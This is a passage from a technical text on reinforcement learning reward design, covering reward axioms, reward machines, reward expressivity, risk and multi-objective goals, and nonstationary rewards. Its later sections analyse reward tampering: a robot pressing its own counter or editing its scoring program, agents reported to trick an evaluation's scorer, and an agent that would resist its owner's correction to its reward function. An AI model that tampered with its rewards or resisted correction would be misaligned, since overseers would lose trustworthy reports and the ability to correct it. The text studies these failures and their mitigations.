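so gamma(v) would have to be −1. Even if negative discounts were allowed, the recursion would be u(v·h) = 1 − u(h), which gives three visits a utility of 1. The resulting goal would be to visit the kitchen an odd number of times.

A quick check is to put the same step in front of two ways of continuing and see whether the preference between them reverses. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) assume that the preference never changes, an axiom they call Memoryless: A is at least as good as B exactly when t·A (step t followed by A) is at least as good as t·B. Bowling and colleagues prove that Memoryless and the first four axioms together give the same recursion, except that discounts may also exceed 1. Their theorem also allows discounts of 0, but the proof assumes that discounts are positive. Memoryless fails at a discount of 0, because t·A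 and t·B are then equally good even if A is better than B.

The goal of visiting the kitchen exactly once needs only one extra bit in the state, which records whether the robot has been there. A visit earns 1 if the bit is off and −1 if it is on. If runs have a fixed length and no discount, the return is 1 for one visit and 0 for none or two, so exactly one visit is best. But three visits have a return of −1, so if all failures should count equally, the state must distinguish "once" from "more than once".

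The robot's policy must be able to use the bit too. If only the program that computes rewards can read it, the robot has to apply the same rule at the kitchen door every time. The absence of a discount also matters. With a discount of 0.9 per step, visits at steps 0 and 20 have a return of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88, while a single visit at step 10 has a return of only 0.35, so the reward favours some failures over some successes.

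### Reward machines

A reward machine generalizes this repair. It is a small automaton with a finite number of memory states. After each transition, it reads a label describing what happened, such as "entered the kitchen", then updates its memory state and outputs a reward. It needs three memory states for the kitchen goal.

| Memory state | Label | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| not visited | entered the kitchen | visited once | 1 |
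| visited once | entered the kitchen | visited too often | −1 |
| visited too often | entered the kitchen | visited too often | 0 |

All other labels leave the memory state unchanged and give a reward of 0.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives a mining example. An agent has to find equipment, collect gold or platinum, and take it to a market. When it reaches the market, it earns 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. A trap ends the run with no reward. The reward for entering the market depends on what the agent did earlier. If the state includes both the agent's position and the reward machine's memory state, the reward is Markov again, and standard methods such as Q-learning can find the best policy.

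The larger state slows learning, but the machine can partly offset this because it determines what reward each transition would have earned in every memory state. A learner can therefore update its estimates for all memory states after a single move. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses an office with 15 × 11 = 165 positions, in which a robot earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for visiting three places in order. Four memory states track the robot's progress, so the combined model has 4 × 165 = 660 states.

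Krug and Neider see the labels as the main obstacle, because someone has to write a program that recognises the relevant events, and a new task may need new labels. Their version replaces the labels with conditions on the state itself, such as a range of coordinates, and can learn the machine from experience. Learning a machine is harder when the rewards are noisy. Corazza and colleagues explain that if the reward for ore varies with its purity and market price, earlier methods either find no consistent machine or build one that is far too large because it fits the noise. Their method fits expected rewards instead. This is enough to find the best policy, because two machines that give the same expected rewards after every sequence of labels have the same best policies.

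Finite memory also limits which goals a reward machine can express. "Visit the kitchen as often as the lobby" requires tracking the difference between the two visit counts, which can grow without bound if runs have no maximum length.

### Which policies a reward can single out

A designer often has to work with a fixed environment and a fixed set of states. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies what Markov rewards can express under these constraints. In its setup, a designer, Alice, wants an agent, Bob, to perform a task but can only give him rewards. Alice may describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. An ordering of trajectories can cover instructions such as reaching the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal within 20.

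"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that for each kind of task description it considers, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. The simplest case has two states and two actions. Suppose a patrol robot moves between two rooms on a timetable that its actions don't affect. In each room it can circle left or right, and Alice wants it to circle in the same direction in both.

Since the robot's actions don't affect where it is, every policy has the same discounted numbers of visits to the two rooms, d_1 and d_2. The value of circling left in the first room and right in the second is

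V(left,right) = d_1 × R(1,left) + d_2 × R(2,right),

and the other three values have the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

V(left,left) + V(right,right) = V(left,right) + V(right,left),

because each side contains all four rewards once, with the same weights. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of rewards can do this.

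Suppose the robot starts in the first room, alternates between the rooms, and has a discount of 0.9. Then d_1 = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 and d_2 = 4.74. A reward of 1 for circling left in either room gives the following values.

| First room | Second room | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 10 | yes |
| left | right | 5.26 | no |
| right | left | 4.74 | no |
| right | right | 0 | yes |

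This reward ranks one acceptable policy first of the four and the other last, below both unacceptable ones. It is good enough if the designer only needs the robot to learn some acceptable policy, but it is misleading as a score for comparing policies. A memory bit that records the direction in the previous room would solve the problem, because the reward could then be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

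Abel and colleagues' example uses the opposite goal, taking a different action in each state. They say that no reward function can express it, whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom. Abel and colleagues' 2021 paper also describes a less serious failure, in which Alice accepts one policy but rejects another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce the same histories, so someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer either.

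The theorem shows only that such tasks exist in some environments. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate it informally as holding for any finite environment, which is too strong. For example, in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others can express any set of acceptable policies.

### Deciding whether a reward exists

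Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first lists the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. It then computes each policy's discounted visits to every state-action pair, so that "this policy is better than that one" becomes a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. A linear program looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible margin. It restricts the rewards to a fixed range because the margin could otherwise grow without limit. If the largest margin is zero, no suitable reward function exists.

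Checking only the neighbours is enough because improving an unacceptable policy in one state at a time can always turn it into an optimal one. The optimal policy under the rewards found must be acceptable, so the policy just before the first acceptable one in this sequence is a neighbour. The original policy is therefore no better than that neighbour, which is worse than every acceptable policy.

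For the can-collecting robot, suppose the only acceptable policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. This policy has three neighbours. If the robot starts with a high battery and the discount is 0.9, the discounted visits are as follows.

| Battery high | Battery low | Visits with high battery | Visits with low battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | recharge | 9.174 | 0.826 |
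| search | search | 8.364 | 1.636 |
| search | wait | 5.263 | 4.737 |
| wait | recharge | 10 | 0 |

A reward of 1 for searching with a high battery and 0 for everything else gives the policies values of 9.174, 8.364, 5.263 and 0. The acceptable policy has the highest value, so this reward expresses the task, even though it has no term for rescues or recharging.

The algorithms run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This result depends on allowing any real number as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that a version with only finitely many reward values is NP-hard, so no efficient method for it is known.

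A task may also have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove this with an example that has two states and two actions. One action keeps the agent in its current state and the other moves it to the other state, and the actions swap effects between the two environments. The acceptable policies lead the agent to settle in one state in the first environment and in the other state in the second, so a reward that depends only on the state would have to be reversed between environments. Their proof doesn't cover rewards that depend on both state and action, R(s,a). In this example, such a reward would solve the problem, because the designer could reward the correct action in each state.

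To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and two acceptable policies per set. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. In nearly all settings, some sampled tasks had no Markov reward. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became more different, as the patrol example would suggest. Fewer tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies had to be equally good as well as better than the others. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

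The second experiment used a 4 × 3 grid with a goal and a fire, in which moves slip sideways with probability 0.35. A Q-learning agent trained for 250 episodes of 10 steps on a reward designed for two very cautious policies, and the experiment was repeated 50 times. The agent quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent's policy still matched slightly less well at the end of training. The usual rewards describe a less cautious task, so this difference is not a defect in learning. The faster learning with the designed reward is unsurprising, since that reward already contained detailed knowledge of the desired policies.

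### Goals that involve risk

Some goals concern the spread of returns as well as their average. Suppose an agent's first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its designer scores a policy by its mean total reward minus c times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, so the score is 1.5 − 0.25c. Always choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of 1 every time, so the variance is 0 and the score is 1. The second policy is better whenever c is above 2.

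This policy has to remember the first result. Bowling and colleagues, who use this example, attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and propose adding the missing information to the state. With the running total in the state and c = 4, a designer could give a single reward of G − 4 × (G − 1)² at the end, where G is the total. The opposite policy then scores 1 and always taking the 1 scores −0.5.

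The repair reproduces the best policy in this problem but not the whole ranking, because a variance penalty also violates independence. With c = 4, a certain total of 1 scores 1 and a certain total of 0 scores 0, so the designer prefers the 1. If each is mixed with an equal chance of 0, the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, while the second is still a certain 0 and scores 0. The designer now prefers the second, and adding memory can't change this because the reversal depends only on the lotteries.

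Other attitudes to risk satisfy independence. If the designer assigns a utility to each run's total and maximizes its expected value, independence holds even if the utility function strongly penalizes low totals. The shop that wanted the best chance of a total of at least 7.5 has a goal of this kind. If the state includes the running total, a final reward of 1 for reaching 7.5 and 0 otherwise makes the expected return equal to the probability of success. The claim in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) that the axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives is therefore too broad.

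Abel and Ho describe work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) that uses states that track the return so far, for goals like keeping a total within a range. Tracking this total can make the state space very large. If the total is discounted, the state also needs the current step number or discount weight, so that the agent can work out how much the next reward will add.

### Several objectives

A taxi should be safe, punctual and economical, and a single reward has to combine these aims. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) argue that a scalar reward can do this by representing weighted combinations of objectives. They also argue that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. This claim about what produces intelligence differs from Sutton's earlier hypothesis about goals, but both require that a single number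 can represent competing aims.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose the robot's policies are scored on cans collected and on quietness. Policy A scores (10, 0), policy B scores (0, 10) and policy C scores (4, 4). If the weights add up to 1, C's weighted sum is always 4, while the larger of A's and B's is at least 5. C therefore never ranks highest, even if the office would much prefer a robot that does both jobs tolerably.

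A defender of scalar reward can answer that the designer doesn't have to use a weighted sum. If the state contains the running totals for both objectives, the designer can set a final reward equal to the smaller total, which gives C a return of 4 and A and B a return of 0. This works if the office judges each run by its own totals. If it judges only long-run averages, choosing A or B at random averages (5, 5), which is better than C on both objectives.

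Limits on averages are harder to express. A constrained MDP maximizes one expected total while keeping another above a threshold, and Bowling and colleagues point out that such goals can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose the robot's expected score for quietness must be at least 0. A careful policy collects 2 cans and scores 0 for quietness, a noisy one collects 5 and scores −1, and an idle one collects none and scores +1. The careful policy is better than the noisy one, which breaks the rule. But if each is mixed with an even chance of idling, both mixtures satisfy the rule, and the noisy one is better because it collects an average of 2.5 cans rather than 1. This violates independence because mixing both policies with the same alternative has reversed the preference between them.

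Continuity fails for a similar reason. Suppose one acceptable policy collects 5 cans at a quietness of exactly 0, and another collects 2 cans at the same quietness. Mixing the first with even a tiny chance of the noisy policy breaks the rule, so no such mixture is exactly as good as the 2-can policy.

Among the careful, noisy and idle policies, the best option is to choose between noisy and idle at random, which collects 2.5 cans on average and satisfies the rule. A scalar reward of cans plus 2.5 times quietness gives both the noisy and the idle policy 2.5 and the careful one 2. The random choice is then optimal, but so is the noisy policy, which breaks the rule. No weight makes the random choice strictly best, because its expected return is the average of the noisy and idle policies' returns. If the rule applied to every run instead of the average, the designer could add the remaining noise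 allowance to the state and penalize runs that exceed it.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that vector rewards, which give a separate number for each objective, are the more general case, since a scalar is a vector with one component. An agent that learns from separate numbers can adapt quickly if its priorities change, whereas an agent that has received only their sum has no record of the parts. This is a good reason to log the parts separately even when a single sum is the right goal for now. Bowling and colleagues cite Miura's (2022) proof that vector rewards can express strictly more tasks than scalar ones, but note that the extra tasks violate at least one of the axioms. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the designer is willing to give up that axiom.

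### Values that cannot be compared

Completeness, the axiom that any two outcomes can be compared, has the most obvious philosophical opponents. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as justice and mercy can be compared at all. Experiences such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast may raise the same question. The economist Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without completeness in 1962. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan conclude that anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts that everything can be compared, and should ask whether that is appropriate for the goal.

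Completeness allows indifference but not incomparability, and the two are easy to confuse. A small improvement to one option can help to distinguish them. Suppose an office manager can't choose between 20 more cans a week and one more quiet meeting. If she is indifferent, she should prefer 21 cans to the meeting. If she still can't choose, even though she prefers 21 cans to 20, the original two options are probably incomparable for her. A reward function would give each option a number, and so rank one above the other or score them equally. Even if Alice gives only a partial ordering of policies, the reward function she chooses orders all of them. To leave some pairs of policies unranked, she could use several reward functions and call one policy better than another only if all of them agree.

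Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that completeness fails for living things. They say that grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches and that there is no fact about which is better. They describe an organism's ultimate goal as surviving and replicating well enough, not as maximizing anything, and say that such a goal has no complete ordering. They accept Bowling and colleagues' theorem and dispute only whether biological goals satisfy its conditions.

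The argument about niches shows that evolution doesn't rank species, but an individual grasshopper may still be able to rank its own options. Nor does a goal of surviving well enough violate completeness by itself, since a reward of 1 for acceptable outcomes and 0 for unacceptable ones can represent it. Hamidi and Deacon's second argument is stronger. They treat an animal's needs as limits to stay within, such as gathering food while keeping the expected risk below a survival budget. Such a constrained goal can violate independence in the same way as the limit on the robot's noise. They acknowledge that having several needs is not enough to refute the reward hypothesis, since a fixed formula can combine them and the state can record which need is most urgent.

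The dispute is partly about what a reward function is for. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words and grammar of a language, and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences. On this view, a Markov reward is one goal language among several, and its advantage is that standard planning methods work on it. Constrained goals, temporal logic and average reward can all express goals that it can't. Abel and Ho still suspect that any account of goals that concerns experience can ultimately be expressed as preferences of some kind. Two years earlier, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, they and Harutyunyan had instead treated preferences as just one language for goals and expected that there were others.

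## Checking that the reward is fixed and outside the agent's control

A goal can satisfy all five axioms and still fail in practice, because the reward the agent receives may not come from the reward function in the model. When we write the reward as R(s,a,s'), we assume that the function stays the same over time, that the agent's actions can't alter the function, and that the reward the agent receives at each step equals the function's output.

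Each claim can fail without the others. If half the office starts working from home, a search brings the can-collecting robot fewer cans, so the reward for searching changes. If the robot can edit its own scoring program, its actions can alter the reward function. If the sensor on its bin misses some cans, the reward signal is wrong even though the reward function hasn't changed.

### The designer's goal, the reward function and the reward signal

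The robot's owner wants a tidy office. The reward function represents this goal as 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue, and a counter on the bin produces the signal. If the robot earns a high reward by taking cans people are still drinking from, the reward function is at fault, even if the counter is accurate. A counter that registers some cans twice makes the signal wrong.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the goal and the reward function as separate. In their framework, a fitness function scores an agent's whole history. The optimal reward function is the one that gives a given learning agent the highest expected fitness across a range of environments, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

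Singh and colleagues tested this with simulated agents on a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating ended an agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger raised its fitness by 1. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The agents used Q-learning over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, and the researchers compared 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive rewards for not being hungry. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents were rarely thirsty but gained little fitness.

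*Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them but lose the game. The thirst penalty goes against this advice and still helps, probably because the agents have only one lifetime to learn and the penalty draws them to water early.

The search for such a function is called the reward design problem. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define it by an environment, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm and a fitness function F. The solution is the candidate R with the highest F(pi_R), where pi_R is the policy the algorithm learns from R. Because the algorithm is part of the problem, a reward function that suits one learner may not suit a more capable one. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis also choose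 an agent's internal rewards to serve the designer's goals, and claim that good ones can make up for the agent's limitations.

A high reward is therefore weak evidence that designers got what they wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write reward functions for simulated robots. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reward that came with the environment, but the only raters, two of the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies scored about as well by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place, which few people would mistake for walking, so the fault lay in the supplied reward and not in the learning. Another policy, for scratching a patient's itch, scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force.

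Some goals are hard to write down even for someone who knows what they want. Given enough time, some designers could describe their preferences in a program, but they don't know at the outset which program. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call this specification uncertainty, and therefore treat the designer's true reward function as a random quantity.

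For the robot, different comparisons expose different faults.

| Comparison | Likely cause of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Logged rewards against rewards recomputed from the raw log with an archived copy of R | The scoring program has changed |
| Counter total against a hand count of the bin | The counter is inaccurate, or something has interfered with it |
| Hand count against the owner's opinion of the office | The reward function doesn't express the goal |

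The hand count works because the owner can see things the robot can't. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer observe more than the agent does.

If the counter's errors average zero for every state and action, expected returns stay the same, although learning may be slower. An error tied to one action is more serious. Suppose the robot waits beside a lift, and the vibration makes the counter register one extra can per step. Waiting forever then has a measured return of 20, more than the 18.35 for searching and recharging, but the cans collected are still worth only 10. The owner could fix the counter or subtract 1 from every reading taken while the robot waits.

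### Rewards that change over time

Suppose staff start working from home, and the expected number of cans from a search drops from 2 to 0.5. If gamma = 0.9 and the robot starts with a high battery, searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low is now worth 0.5/0.109 = 4.59, while waiting forever is worth 10. Smaller drops can also change the best policy. Below 1.21 cans per search, the robot should wait instead of recharging when its battery is low, and below 1 it should never search.

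A drop from 2 to 0.5 cans per search is easy to detect. If the number of cans per search has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages of 20 searches before and 20 after has a standard error of about 0.32, so a drop of 1.5 is nearly five standard errors. As before, the comparison should use searches with the same starting state and the same next state, so that a change in the battery isn't mistaken for a change in the reward function.

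When a change follows a known schedule, the modeller can add a clock to the state. If R_t is the reward function at step t, the enlarged model has the fixed reward function

R((s,t),a,(s',t+1)) = R_t(s,a,s').

Suppose the owner knows the date when the office will empty. From that date on, both battery levels are worth 10, because waiting is best. Working backwards from that date gives the following values.

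| Steps before the change | High battery | Low battery | Best action on a low battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | wait |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | wait |
| 2 | 11.81 | 10 | wait |
| 3 | 12.47 | 10.63 | recharge |

The robot should search right up to the change if its battery is high, and stop recharging two steps before the change if its battery is low. These are the same choices as at the end of a run, because a full battery has no extra value after the change.

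If the number of cans follows a daily cycle, combining a clock of 144 ten-minute steps with the two battery levels gives 288 states. A clock that never repeats formally makes the model stationary, but it doesn't help a learner, because the learner encounters each combination of battery level and time at most once. If the reward depends on something observable, such as the number of people in the office, including that in the state is more useful than including the time.

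Pan and colleagues write the most general case with every part of the model indexed by time, including the sets of states and actions. They note that benchmarks often restrict this to a sequence of stationary tasks that differ only in some parts, such as the rewards and transition probabilities.

When nobody can predict the changes, a designer can measure regret, which is the total reward of the best fixed policy in hindsight minus the agent's total. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) studied regret in MDPs whose rewards change arbitrarily. If the robot runs for 1,000 steps and the drop comes halfway, the approximate undiscounted totals are as follows.

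| Behaviour | First 500 steps | Last 500 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and recharge throughout | 909 | 227 | 1,136 |
| Wait throughout | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Switch to waiting 110 steps after the drop | 909 | 440 | 1,349 |
| Switch to waiting at once | 909 | 500 | 1,409 |

Searching and recharging is the best fixed policy over the whole run, so a robot that never reacts to the drop has a regret of zero. A robot that switches 110 steps late has a regret of −213. If the poor period went on, the policy of always waiting would catch up with searching and recharging after about 750 steps, and the regret of a robot that still hadn't reacted would then keep growing. The best fixed policy is therefore a lower standard than a planner with a clock, which could reach 1,409. But measuring regret doesn't require anyone to know the schedule.

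### Why the reward computation belongs to the environment

The robot cannot influence how many people come to the office. Whether it can influence its own reward function depends partly on where the boundary between the agent and the environment lies.

According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the reward computation defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. The computation therefore counts as external to the agent, even when it takes place inside the agent's body.

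Singh and colleagues apply this rule to animals. In the usual diagram, a critic in the outside world produces the rewards. They consider this misleading for animals, whose reward signals arise inside the body, for example in the dopamine system. They divide the environment into external and internal parts and place the critic in the internal part, so the systems that generate an animal's rewards belong to the environment of its decision-making system.

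This rule is a modeling convention and does not physically protect the hardware. An agent acts on its environment, so a counter can be outside the agent and still within reach of its gripper.

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines the reward as a function of the history, the latest action and the resulting observation, r(H_t, A_t, O_{t+1}), rather than as a signal from the environment. The agent can't change this function, but it may be able to change what it observes. The observation can also include a designated reward signal that the function returns unchanged, in which case the two conventions no longer differ.

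### A counter within reach

Suppose the robot can press its own can counter, each press gives a reading of 10, and pressing doesn't affect the battery. If the modeller uses the counter's readings as rewards, the model needs a new action, press, with a reward of 10 in both states. Always pressing returns 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Searching once on a high battery and then always pressing returns 2 + 0.9 × 100 = 92, and starting with any other action returns even less. Always pressing therefore satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so it is the optimal policy in this model.

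Much smaller readings would also make pressing the best action. Pressing is best on a low battery if each press gives more than 1.65, and on a high battery if each press gives more than 2.

If the modeller gives pressing a reward of 0 because it collects no cans, the best policy is again to search and recharge, with a value of 18.35. But this corrects only the model, and a robot that learns from the counter will still receive 10 for each press until someone changes the counter or the program that reads it.

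Large false readings are easy to spot. Without the press action, the robot's returns must lie between −30 and 20, so a return near 100 shows that something is wrong. If a press gave only 2, the returns would stay within these limits, and the owner would have to count the bin's contents by hand to notice the problem.

A cover over the counter would probably be enough for this robot. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found agents working for days to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats.

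### Kinds of reward tampering

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward function, which would encourage the task the user has in mind, from the implemented one, which is usually a computer program. They call the number the agent receives the observed reward. An agent can raise the observed reward through two kinds of tampering.

- Reward function tampering changes the implemented function or the feedback that trains it. The robot would do this if it edited its scoring program so that each can counted as 10.
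- Input tampering changes the relation between the world and the information that the function receives. Pressing the counter is an example, because the scoring program still works as before but the count is false.

The humanoids that hopped and rocked exploited a badly chosen reward function without changing it or its inputs. A standard MDP doesn't contain enough information to identify reward function tampering, because whether tampering occurred depends on which part of the environment counts as the reward function and on what the user intended.

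To check a design, Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram, with arrows showing what can affect what. The intended route for the robot runs from its actions to the cans in the bin and then to the reward. If another route runs through the scoring program or the counter's accuracy, the robot may have an incentive to tamper, unless that influence has no effect on the reward in practice. If no such route exists, and the diagram is right, the robot has no incentive to tamper.

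Their main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1 by standing on two other squares. An agent that maximizes its observed reward sets both to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area.

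### Objectives that remove the incentive

One solution, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to score its plans with its current reward function, even if that function will later change. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a high battery and can spend one step editing its program so that each can counts as 10. The edit itself gives no reward and leaves the battery high. Whether a plan that includes the edit scores higher than one that doesn't depends on which reward function the robot uses to score them.

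| Scoring method | Edit first | Don't edit |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards the robot will observe | 166.5 | 18.35 |
| The current function, taking into account that the edit will change later choices | 15.05 | 18.35 |
| The current function, ignoring the edit's effect on later choices | 16.51 | 18.35 |

After the edit, the reward for cans would outweigh the penalty for rescues, so the robot would search even on a low battery. Always searching is worth 16.73 under the current function, or 15.05 if it starts one step later. A robot that doesn't account for how the edit will change its later choices expects to keep searching and recharging, which is worth 0.9 × 18.35 = 16.51 after the same delay.

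Both ways of using the current function remove the reason to edit, but they differ when the owner wants to change the program. If the new program would make the robot wait forever, its return under the current function would fall from 18.35 to 10. A robot that takes this drop into account would accept a loss of up to 8.35 to prevent the update. In the grid example, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores how the update would affect its later choices has no reason to avoid the user, and it collects diamonds as intended. But it can't prepare for likely updates and has no incentive to protect its reward function from accidents.

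These results hold only if the reward function scores states of the world, not which function is in use, and affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, for example, an agent might want to change its function to convince them that it will cooperate.

Alternatively, the agent can treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and learn about it from the user's behaviour. Falsifying the evidence wouldn't change the fact, so the agent gains nothing by misleading itself. But the designer has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to their intentions, since the agent never observes the intended rewards and can't learn this relation from data. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. It may also gather information in unacceptable ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

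A variant uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. This avoids having to specify how behaviour relates to intentions. But the agent has to predict what would have happened under that policy, and it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in that case.

Scoring plans with the current program doesn't stop the robot from pressing its counter, because that program already accepts the false readings. To address this kind of input tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider rewards that depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If a deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a reward function that gives reward only for following that policy would solve the problem. But anyone who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly,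 so the solution is impractical in this form.

Bill Hibbard also proposed rewarding the agent according to its beliefs about the world. A robot rewarded for the cans it believes it has collected would get 0 for pressing if its model were accurate, because pressing puts no cans in the bin. For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the robot's beliefs correctly, and the robot's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has collected a can. Further training can also change how the robot represents its beliefs. If a number that used to mean "can collected" now means "no can", an unchanged reward function will reward the robot for believing it has not collected a can.

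Designers can combine several of these objectives, but none of them supplies a good reward function. Everitt and colleagues support the objectives with causal arguments and small grid examples, and leave developing and testing practical algorithms to later work.

### Agents that never stop learning

Adding a clock or the number of people in the office to the state works only if someone knows what can change. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that the MDP is the wrong starting point for agents that should keep learning as long as they run. A standard MDP has a best fixed policy, so an agent that found it could stop learning. They also cite the big world hypothesis that the world is far more complex than anything an agent can represent, so it will appear to change unpredictably. A real agent also can't return to an earlier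 situation and try again, so it can't estimate an expected return from repeated runs.

One alternative to the MDP gives up the Markov state and the stationary environment but keeps the agent's fixed reward function. It uses a history process, in which the probabilities of the next observation can depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward function, R(a,o), is based on the axioms of Bowling and colleagues.

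Without a best policy for comparison, Bowling and Elelimy evaluate an agent by its deviation regret. For a proposed change to the agent's choice of policy, such as always waiting, this is

The average effect of the change on expected return is (1/T) × sum over t from 1 to T of [expected return from step t with the change − expected return from step t without it].

Both returns cover a limited number of future steps and start from the situation the agent actually reached. If the robot keeps searching and recharging after the drop to 0.5 cans, its expected return from a high battery is 4.59, while waiting would give 10. Each such step adds the difference, about 5.41, to the sum. An agent adapts well if the average approaches zero for every change under consideration.

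The comparison can miss irreversible mistakes because it starts from situations the agent has already reached. If the robot falls into the stairwell it can't climb out of, every policy earns 0 from then on, so the robot's average regret approaches 0. Bowling and Elelimy accept the related objection that two agents' regrets aren't comparable because the agents reach different situations. They concede that benchmarks and leaderboards may still need expected discounted return.

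Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, apply the argument to systems in everyday use. They list four sources of change after deployment: the agent's own actions, outside events, new goals, and situations that training didn't cover. They argue that an agent should keep learning when it can't reach an optimal policy but still receives a reward signal. One example is Cursor Tab, a code-suggestion tool that its developers update every 1.5 to 2 hours using users' reactions. Another is Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, where online learning added over $30 million a year in revenue. They accept fixed policies for problems that a system can solve completely, such as checkers.

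These examples are stronger evidence for continued learning than they are against MDPs. Cursor Tab's training maximizes a one-step reward, R(s,a), and Lyft's system updates value estimates, so both still use parts of the standard theory. A stationary model can be a good approximation for a few hours even if it would fail over a year.

A history process is also formally an MDP if the state contains the entire history, so the dispute is mainly about which further assumptions are useful. Bowling and Elelimy say they are targeting the assumptions that usually accompany MDPs, such as a finite set of states and the ability to return to them. These assumptions make it possible to define a best policy and prove that algorithms find it. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that standard convergence results depend on the Markov property, and ask researchers to work out which guarantees still hold without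 it. For a robot with two battery levels and a daily schedule, an MDP with a clock is simpler and sets a higher standard than regret. The critique applies more strongly to a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes, because nobody can list all the relevant states in advance.

Continued learning also makes it more important that the agent can't alter its reward signal. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can tamper with its rewards when it acts in the same environment that computes them, most clearly when it learns during deployment. A robot with a fixed policy that never presses the counter will never discover that pressing it increases the reward, but one that keeps exploring might. Behdin and colleagues limit their recommendation to signals that developers can trust, and warn that readings from a failing sensor could corrupt what the agent learns. If the robot's owner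 lets it keep learning, someone has to keep counting the cans in the bin by hand.

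## When the evaluator changes or can be influenced

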